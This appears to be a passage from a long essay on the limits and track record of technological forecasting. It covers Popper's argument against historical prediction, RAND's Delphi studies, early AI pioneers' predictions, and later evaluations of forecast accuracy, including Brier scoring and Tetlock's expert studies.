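McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limits on food. Malthus had good reason to, given the knowledge of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Marx may even have helped defeat his own forecast, since capitalists could read his account of capitalism's faults and change their practices.

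Popper considered step 2 almost self-evident. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates his reasoning with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not of the future. Popper admitted that his reasoning was not a proof. He later published a formal proof, which was supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

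Because the proof covers machines as well as people, Popper's limit, unlike Vinge's, doesn't depend on machines overtaking people. Forecasters in 1957 already faced it, and an ultraintelligent machine would face it when predicting its own discoveries. An intelligence explosion would bring the limit closer, though. If ten years of discoveries arrived in one year, so would the surprises among them, and a forecast that would normally have stayed accurate for a decade might do so for only months.

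Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's reasoning is empty. It compares him to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Defining future knowledge as what people don't yet know likewise doesn't show that there will be discoveries nobody foresees. This criticism of the logic is fair, but it makes little practical difference, since the article accepts that the past was full of unexpected discoveries and that the future probably will be too.

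A more damaging objection is that step 3 does not follow from step 2. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. A discovery also can't spoil a forecast unless it affects the thing being forecast, and many discoveries don't. "Strongly influences" in step 1 is therefore too weak to support a conclusion about the whole of history. Popper seems to have recognised this, because he added that his argument refutes predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the events in question.

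### Forecasts that survive the argument

Popper accepted conditional forecasts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought natural science mostly makes predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, so they know the conditions will hold. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. An economist can still say what a particular tax cut would probably do to growth over the next year, as in McDonough's example, but not what the economy will look like in fifty years.

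Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion is conditional in this sense, and so is the result that fully automated research accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Popper's argument affects neither statement, but it counts against any claim to know that r will stay above 1 through many further doublings, because r depends on how hard it is to find ideas that nobody has had yet, which is a fact about future knowledge.

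Physical limits apply however clever the machines are. Sandberg points out that, because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space that a civilisation can reach in time t is at most

(4/3)πc³t³

where c is the speed of light. After a thousand years of expansion at that speed, doubling the volume would take another 260 years, and after ten thousand years it would take another 2,600. An economy that needs ever more matter and energy therefore cannot keep doubling every 20 years. Knowledge and culture may be less tightly constrained, as Sandberg notes, but there is also a limit on stored information. An object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can hold at most about 10^43 bits.

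These limits are too loose to help much with planning for the next few decades. A disk drive weighing about a kilogram now holds a few hundred trillion bits. If that capacity doubled every two years, it would take about 190 years to reach Sandberg's limit. The limits also depend on present physics, which a future discovery could revise, so Popper's argument weakens even these forecasts a little.

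A forecaster can also predict how well a technology will perform without predicting the discoveries behind it, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. Popper's argument about knowledge doesn't rule this out, but he separately objected to relying on trends. A trend, unlike a scientific law, can end when conditions change, so he thought no scientific prediction could rest on a trend alone. He named technical progress among the trends that people mistake for laws.

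Kurzweil seems to make this mistake with his "law of accelerating returns", and the blogger Christian Perone criticises his singularity forecasts as a modern form of historicism. The objection is weaker against someone who says only that a trend will probably continue and gives a margin of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper did not deny that observing trends can be useful in practice.

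### Degrees of predictability

Bostrom thinks predictability is a matter of degree and varies from one aspect of the future to another, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether the future is predictable. Ruling out a single scenario is a kind of prediction, and so is having grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another. If a forecaster considers four scenarios equally likely and then finds a good reason to dismiss one, the others rise only from 25 to 33 percent each, but anyone whose plans relied on the dismissed scenario has to change them.

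Bostrom considers it implausible that the human condition will stay roughly as it is, because change would have to stop for good soon after a period when it was exceptionally fast. This argument does not establish what will replace the present condition, but it is a reason not to assume by default that little will change.

The distant future is also sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom imagines a traveller whose position is very hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will certainly be at her destination after five hours. As in the chess example, this prediction depends on knowing an aim. If nobody knows where she is going and she can cover 100 kilometres an hour, she could be anywhere within 100 kilometres of her starting point after one hour and anywhere within 500 after five, which makes the area to search 25 times as large.

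Bostrom argues that people can foresee some distant technology without knowing anybody's aims in detail. He conjectures that scientific and technological effort, unless it effectively ceases, will eventually produce every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Drexler's "theoretical applied science" offers a way to identify some of these capabilities in advance, by using established physical laws and computer simulations to study devices that nobody can build yet. If both ideas are right, people could know something about the technology of the distant future even with little idea of what will appear in the next ten years.

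The conjecture could be false. Some capability might remain too difficult however long people try, or might depend on a technology that nobody ever chooses to develop. Even if the conjecture is true, forecasters can't use it to predict when a capability will arrive or whether and how anyone will use it, which is much of what people want to know about a world with superhuman machines.

In a paper on the social effects of nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that planners can do without such forecasts and called predictability "irrelevant". In their view, preparing for the future takes a base of knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom replies that all of these depend on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present helps only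 if it reveals something about the future. Choosing an institution that will adapt well also requires predicting which kinds will.

He is right that they need some prediction, but Crow and Sarewitz had said only that preparation doesn't require *accurate* prediction. A fire brigade can prepare without knowing which house will burn next, but it has to expect that there will be fires, that they will be about as frequent as before, and that water will put most of them out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how detailed a forecast has to be.

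Bostrom also thinks there may be traps that people can avoid only if they see them coming. Institutions can adapt to a problem when they respond faster than it grows. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The explosion in the earlier worked example takes less than a year and a half, so a law proposed at the start would arrive long after the systems it was written for had become obsolete. To have rules ready in time, legislators would have to start before the explosion, with at least a rough idea of what they were preparing for.

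## What did forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s think they could know?

Technological forecasting first became an organised activity in military planning. In November 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán what science could do for air power in the decades after the war. His group's multi-volume report, *Toward New Horizons*, followed in December 1945. It predicted supersonic aircraft and long-range guided missiles, and recommended research for the military to fund. Arnold also helped to set up Project RAND, whose first report, in 1946, was a design for an artificial satellite, eleven years before the Soviet Union launched one. The project became an independent institute, the RAND Corporation, in 1948.

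Engineers could work out from known physics that a satellite was possible. Planners also wanted to know when such technologies would arrive and how people would use them, but no theory covered that. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay from the 1960s, called forecasting an art with few textbooks, whose basic tool was extrapolation. Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer of RAND looked for tested methods of long-range forecasting and found almost none.

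Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, justified attempting long-range forecasts despite the difficulty because governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead. Every such plan contains a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Bostrom's reply to Crow and Sarewitz rests on the same point. If planners have to rely on intuition, they might as well collect it carefully from experts.

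### The Delphi method

The usual way to collect expert opinion was to put the experts round a table. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, listed problems with this method. The member with the most authority or the loudest voice persuades the others with bad arguments. People don't like to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Once a majority forms, the rest tend to join it.

RAND's alternative, the Delphi method, did away with the meeting. Norman Dalkey and Helmer had first tried it in the 1950s, on the question of how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. In the version Helmer described, the experts never meet, and they answer four questionnaires:

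1. Each expert estimates, say, the year in which a certain machine will exist.
2. The organisers send everyone the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Each expert may revise. Anyone whose new answer lies outside the middle half has to give a reason.
3. The organisers circulate the new figures with a summary of those reasons. Experts revise again, and anyone still outside has to explain why the opposing arguments failed to persuade them.
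4. The experts see these criticisms and revise for the last time. The final median serves as the group's answer.

Anonymity keeps loud participants from dominating and spares experts public embarrassment, but some pressure to conform remains. Only people whose estimates are far from the median have to explain them, and Helmer noticed that participants without strong convictions moved towards the median. Gordon and Helmer admitted that the feedback exerted a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". A narrower range of estimates at the end may therefore mean that the experts have learned from one another, or only that some of them didn't want to write an explanation.

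Helmer reported one small test of such forecasts against events. In November 1965, twenty business-school teachers in Los Angeles forecast ten economic indices for the last quarter of that year and for 1966, and ranked their own competence on each. The median forecast of those who ranked themselves highest was closer to the truth than the median of the whole group in about 13 of the 20 cases. Helmer called this promising, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight, and the forecasts reached only about a year ahead.

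### The 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people answered each one.

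In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The answers gave a list of 49. In the second, each expert divided the probability of each item happening among a series of periods, such as 1972 to 1978. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance of having happened. They published the median and quartiles of these years as a bar with a peak at the median, on a time scale that ended in "never".

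They followed two of the items in detail:

| Development | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median forecast for personality drugs moved forward by 67 years in about four months. Across all the repeated questions, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. Gordon and Helmer didn't attribute all of these changes to argument. They had reworded many of the questions between rounds, and the panels' membership kept changing.

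The forecast about machine intelligence shows how much the wording mattered. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked instead when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round, they explained that "understand" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. The median in that round was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

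Three years later Helmer used this machine as his example of how Delphi works. He wrote that the procedure had moved the median to a much earlier date, presumably because the experts had heard convincing arguments. But most of the apparent convergence came from changing the question to an easier one. After that change, the median moved by only five years.

### What happened to the forecasts

Five of the panels' forecasts have published medians and quartiles and a reasonably clear outcome:

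| Forecast | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, inexpensive and effective contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Roughly right, though the pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers came to inform most planning, but people still made the main decisions in 1997 |
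| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station in 2026 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines still work against particular diseases |

General-purpose systems that could attempt a printed IQ test, including its diagrams, arrived only in the 2020s. Even now, a system's high score is hard to interpret because its training data may have included the questions.

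The automation panel also expected machines to take over enough office work and services to displace a quarter of the workforce of the time. Its chart lists events in order of their median dates, which places this one between 1974 and 1979. Computers did take over a lot of clerical work, but other jobs appeared, and the number of people at work in the United States rose by about 40 percent between 1964 and 1979. A third of the panel had expected social upheaval, while the majority thought retraining, new kinds of jobs and other measures would prevent the worst of it.

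The space panel was most accurate about events that already had a timetable. It predicted that people would first land on the Moon between 1968 and 1970, and they did so in July 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the close agreement on such dates to the space programme's firm schedule. Beyond that schedule, the panel expected a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. It was in effect extending a trend driven by a very large budget, which Congress began to cut in the late 1960s.

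Forecasters sometimes predicted too little change. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, 18 percent below the actual 6.2 billion. Von Foerster's doomsday formula, which used no experts, was 13 percent too high for the same year. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected this too soon.

RAND's own retrospective on the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counts automated translation among the many predictions that came true. That is fair if the question is whether it would ever exist, but the science panel's median date fell between 1971 and 1975. In 1966 an official US committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and none in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled funding for the research (Muehlhauser, 2016). Passable translation of everyday text reached the public decades later. Ignoring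 the dates when scoring such forecasts makes the forecasters look far better than they were.

### What Gordon and Helmer claimed

Gordon and Helmer wrote in their summary that "no claims are made, or can be made, for the reliability" of the predictions, and they gave reasons. The panels were small, and their members were not equally expert on every question. Perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous. For example, the panel's median date for "reliable weather forecasts" was 1975, but nobody had specified how reliable the forecasts had to be. The emphasis on medians could also hide the view of a lone dissenter who was right, and Gordon and Helmer thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

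They also said that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. They accepted this limit, which is close to the one Popper had described seven years earlier, and forecast what they could within it. For the year 2100, they said they were not claiming a consensus and listed only developments that thoughtful people found conceivable.

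One panel member raised a different difficulty, which is that a forecast can change what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer answered with some algebra. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after somebody has announced that its probability is x. A forecast that takes its own effect into account needs a value x₀ for which

f(x₀) = x₀

If f has no sudden jumps, at least one such value exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major war is 30 percent minus half of whatever figure the experts announce. If they announce 30 percent, alarmed governments reduce the chance to 15 percent and the forecast is wrong. If they announce 20 percent, the chance becomes 20 percent and the forecast is right. So there is no logical contradiction in forecasting such events, although the forecaster still has to know how people will react. (Gordon and Helmer credited a fuller treatment to a 1954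 article by Herbert Simon, who was soon to make some famous forecasts about AI.)

The war panel's median forecast was a 20 percent chance of another major war within 25 years. Gordon and Helmer called this risk intolerable and appraised measures for reducing it, so they hoped it could be brought below the forecast. Other forecasters had similar aims. Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967) uses its forecasts for 2000 mainly to discuss how forecasting shapes society. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener drew up a list of a hundred likely innovations for the Commission on the Year 2000, an American group of scholars. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the commission described its purpose as suggesting "alternative futures" more than predicting or prophesying.

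Helmer was more confident in the method than in any particular date. He thought the social sciences were on the verge of a revolution, and that computers would give them data-processing power like that which had made the atomic bomb possible. He believed the future was no longer unforeseeable, since people could estimate the probabilities of many possible futures and partly control them. The study he had just published gave little support for this, because nobody yet knew whether its probabilities were accurate.

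### The AI pioneers

The forecasts that people now quote as proof of the period's arrogance mostly came from individual AI researchers.

Alan Turing made the earliest of these forecasts. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would do so well on this test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute tests, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early. He had called the forecast a conjecture, and it concerned only a short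 conversation. In a 1952 radio discussion, a colleague asked him how long it would be before a machine could succeed with no questions barred, and he said at least a hundred years.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made four forecasts in a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and they published in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk.

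Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He first published it in 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980, though writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his prediction had failed by the mid-1990s. Within eight years, I. J. Good moved his expected date for an ultraintelligent machine from 1978 to about 1994.

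### Were they simply overconfident?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and looked up many of the original predictions in context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

Muehlhauser's clearest example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, isn't a very reliable source, because he misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another pioneer of the field, that such a machine would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977, by which time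 the field had been through its first disappointments.

Muehlhauser also thinks that the context softens Simon's sentence of 1960, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in some kinds of work, such as jobs on rough ground or face to face with customers. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. If a machine does bookkeeping a hundred times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, it makes sense to have the machine keep the books and the person dig. Simon's forecast about employment in 1980 was therefore moderate, but the context doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

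The optimism may have gone beyond the famous quotations. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal that seemed plausible at the time.

Still, the sample is tiny. Of the 65 published forecasts in a collection that Muehlhauser examined, only five date from before 1971. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast at all, and a researcher who expected slow progress had less reason to write one. Those who did speak up are easy to find:

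- J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, expected people and computers to work as partners for a long time before machines could think alone. In 1960 he guessed that this period might last fifteen years, then added that it might be "10 or 500".
- John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky bet in 1961 that an existing IBM computer could read print faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.
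- Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would take a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job.
- The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that success on simple problems did not show that the same methods would work on hard ones. RAND published it, a year after its own panel had forecast the high-IQ machine.

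Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. He guesses that if he had studied the question for under fifteen hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, because nobody can now read Dreyfus without knowing how things turned out.

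Shannon also warned that predictions are more often too timid than too bold, because people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. He added that nobody foresees sudden changes, so forecasters predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is the best evidence of how widespread the optimism was. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 percent chose a date within 20 years, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50. Simon's schedule was a minority view by then, though some people may have lengthened their estimates since the 1960s. But 59 percent still expected human-level machines by 2022, so the typical expert was also too optimistic, though less so than the famous ones.

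A forecaster who named too early a date was overconfident only if he was too sure of it. The survey didn't record how sure anyone was, and neither Simon nor Minsky attached a probability to his date. The Delphi panels allow a better test, because Gordon and Helmer also asked several of them for the year by which they were 90 percent confident the event would have happened. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave an even chance. At that ratio, the experts would have been 90 percent sure of fusion power by about 2004, of the high-IQ machine by about 2011 and of general immunisation by about 2018. All three dates passed without the event, which should happen to only one such forecast in ten. But these are three failures out of more than a hundred dated forecasts, and the ratio is an average that may not fit each of them, so they show that the panels could be badly overconfident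 but not how often they were.

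## How did forecasters find out how often they were wrong?

RAND could not wait until the year 2000 to learn whether its panels were any good, so its researchers tried the Delphi method on questions whose answers they could look up. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes a series of experiments from the previous year. Students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They answered once, saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and answered again. Dalkey scored each group by comparing its median with the truth:

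error = |ln(median / true answer)|

A perfect median scores 0. A median that is twice the true answer scores 0.69, and so does one that is half of it.

On the second round, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the feedback changed a group's answer, the new answer was better 64 percent of the time, but the improvement was small. The average error of one set of 1968 groups fell from 1.04 to 1.00, which is equivalent to a median being wrong by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2.8.

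Dalkey could explain part of the improvement. People who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, five fairly confident people average 110, and five unsure people average 190. The group's mean is 150. If the confident people keep their answers and the unsure people move halfway towards the mean, to an average of 170, the group's mean falls to 140. That is closer to the true answer, even though nobody has learned anything new about the subject.

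Two of his results counted against the way RAND had been using the method. The answers converged much more than they improved, so agreement after feedback was a poor sign of accuracy. Circulating the outliers' reasons did not make groups more accurate either, though Helmer had supposed that his experts changed their answers because of convincing arguments.

In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) gave 151 students 40 questions about events up to about six months ahead, because an almanac figure is not a forecast. The researchers could score only 32 of the questions. The answers to the other eight were too complicated to obtain, or no published statistic matched the wording. Each of eight groups answered half of the questions. Feedback improved a group's median 45 times, worsened it 14 times and left it unchanged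 69 times. This was better than the result with almanac questions, but the final medians were still wrong by a factor of about two and a half on average, and the answers again converged far more than they improved.

None of this showed whether experts could forecast new technology decades ahead. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, complained in *Delphi Assessment* that hardly anyone had tried to find out. He judged about 150 Delphi studies against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. The studies rarely defined who counted as an expert, often asked vague questions, and almost never compared the forecasts with events. He added that the experts' judgements stopped being independent after the first round, since everyone then knew what the others had answered. He advised governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

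Sackman expected the objection that a Delphi study isn't a psychological test. He answered that any research on people needs proper samples and some check on its results. This is fair, but showing that the forecasts were unchecked didn't show that they were wrong, and he said himself that his verdict on most Delphi results was unproven.

In one of his examples, the economist Victor Zarnowitz had compared eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output with the actual figures for 1953 to 1963. The experts missed by an average of 10 billion dollars, or about 2 percent. A forecast that added the previous year's increase to the previous year's output would have missed by 12 billion. The experts' small error is therefore weak evidence of skill, because a rule requiring no expertise would have done almost as well.

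### Forecasts that had come due

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared what happened with predictions Americans had made in those fifty years about future technologies and their effects. He counted a prediction as successful if it had come true or was coming true. Fewer than half succeeded, even under this generous rule, which allows a prediction to be decades late.

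Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. The clearest difference was that people predicted technical changes better than the effects of those changes. To predict an effect, a forecaster has to be right about both the device and what people will do with it.

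Muehlhauser reached a similar view from reading old predictions and histories of invention. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he suggested that futurists had been fairly good at predicting what would be technically feasible, and better than the educated opinion of their time. But they often expected these technologies too early, and they showed little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences or which inventions would sell. He presented this as an impression and said a systematic survey was still needed.

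To find the source of the errors, the political scientist William Ascher compared several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with the actual figures. In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), he reported that the choice of method mattered surprisingly little. Accuracy depended mostly on what he called core assumptions, the forecaster's basic beliefs about the setting in which a trend would continue. If those were wrong, using a more elaborate model did not correct the forecast.

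Many core assumptions were wrong because they were old, a problem Ascher called "assumption drag". American demographers, for example, kept using the low birth rates of the 1930s in their projections after the baby boom had begun. Recent forecasts tended to be more accurate than older ones, partly because their assumptions were less out of date. Forecasters should therefore check whether the conditions behind a trend still hold before trying to improve the equation used to project it. This can be hard to do, since in 1946 nobody could be sure whether the rise in births was a lasting change or a brief effect of soldiers coming home.

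### A hundred "very likely" innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

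Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list once the century was over. He asked eight people with industrial and academic experience in various sciences to rate every forecast separately on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
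4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred did. The rule was not especially strict, since a forecast that four judges rated 1 and the other four rated 3 would pass with an average of exactly 2, even though half the judges thought it had not happened.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

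Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He attributes the difference to the technologies behind computing, which were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and kept doing so. Falling costs also let more people experiment with them, which helped sustain the trend. He recommends that forecasters look for similar trends today.

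This fits the evidence that extrapolation works while the cause of the trend lasts, but it is weaker evidence than 80 percent suggests, because most of the computing forecasts relied on the same trend in electronics. If chips had stopped improving in 1975, many of these forecasts would have failed together. Many of Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts may therefore reflect a single correct judgment about that trend.

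In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) found Albright's method reasonable enough that he didn't score the list again. He asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" that each innovation would arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations would arrive by then, they were far too confident.

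They could have meant only that 90 to 95 of the forecasts each had a great likelihood of success. Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" might mean anything from 65 to 90 percent. Even at the bottom of both ranges, 90 forecasts with a 65 percent chance each should produce about 58 successes, still well above 45.

He prefers the stronger reading because Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, each of the hundred innovations on the main list must have had a chance above 83 percent. The argument isn't conclusive, because the lists could have overlapped. Kahn and Wiener may have thought the least likely innovation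 on the main list was no likelier than the most likely one on the second.

Muehlhauser also warns that the 45 percent figure is hard to interpret. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were, so there is no benchmark like Zarnowitz's rule to compare it with. Kahn and Wiener also said elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of sentences that look very much like predictions.

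The judges' agreement also depended on wording. They agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which would be hard to clearly prove wrong in any century. The successful forecast about lasers was instead too specific. It listed eight uses, including welding, communication and power transmission. Industry had adopted lasers for welding long before 2000, but hardly anyone used them to transmit power, so a strict judge could have marked the whole forecast wrong because of that one use.

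### How to score a probability

Much of this argument would have been unnecessary if Kahn and Wiener had given a probability for each innovation. Weather forecasters were already doing this. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score forecasts such as "a 70 percent chance of rain", and from the mid-1960s the American public received such forecasts every day.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, her calibration is perfect at that level. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For N yes-or-no events, in its most common form, it is

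Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Somebody who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as large.)

Two imaginary forecasters, Karl and Ruth, assess the same ten inventions, five of which appear by the deadline. Karl gives each a 90 percent chance. Ruth gives five of them an 80 percent chance, and four appear. She gives the other five a 20 percent chance, and one appears.

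| Forecaster | Probability given | Appeared | Did not appear | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.10 |
| Ruth | 80% | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Ruth | 20% | 1 | 4 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

Karl's Brier score is 4.10 / 10, or 0.41. Ruth's is 1.60 / 10, or 0.16. Karl would have scored better by giving every invention a 50 percent chance. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, since half the inventions appeared, but nobody could have used them to judge which ones to expect. Ruth's forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they separate the likely inventions from the unlikely ones.

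A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. Suppose she believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90 percent, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25.

If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their hundred innovations a 90 percent chance of happening, their Brier score would be 0.45 based on Albright's results, which is worse than Karl's.

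The score is very noisy when there are few forecasts. If one more of Ruth's likely inventions had missed the deadline, her score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.22. A weather forecaster gets a new result every day and can learn within a year whether she is overconfident, but someone forecasting technology thirty years ahead may retire before seeing a single result.

### Experts under test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided part of this problem by asking many people about the nearer future. From the 1980s he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, and the experts gave a probability to each. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), after scoring more than 80,000 probabilities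 with measures derived from Brier's.

On average, the experts did little better than giving every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders, which agrees with Wise. About 15 percent of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

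Tetlock called forecasters who explained everything by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many small ideas "foxes", after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were better calibrated, but they did not beat the best statistical rules. Tetlock's questions were about politics and the economy, so his results are indirect evidence about technology forecasting. They are also the best reason to think that Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence was not unique to futurists.

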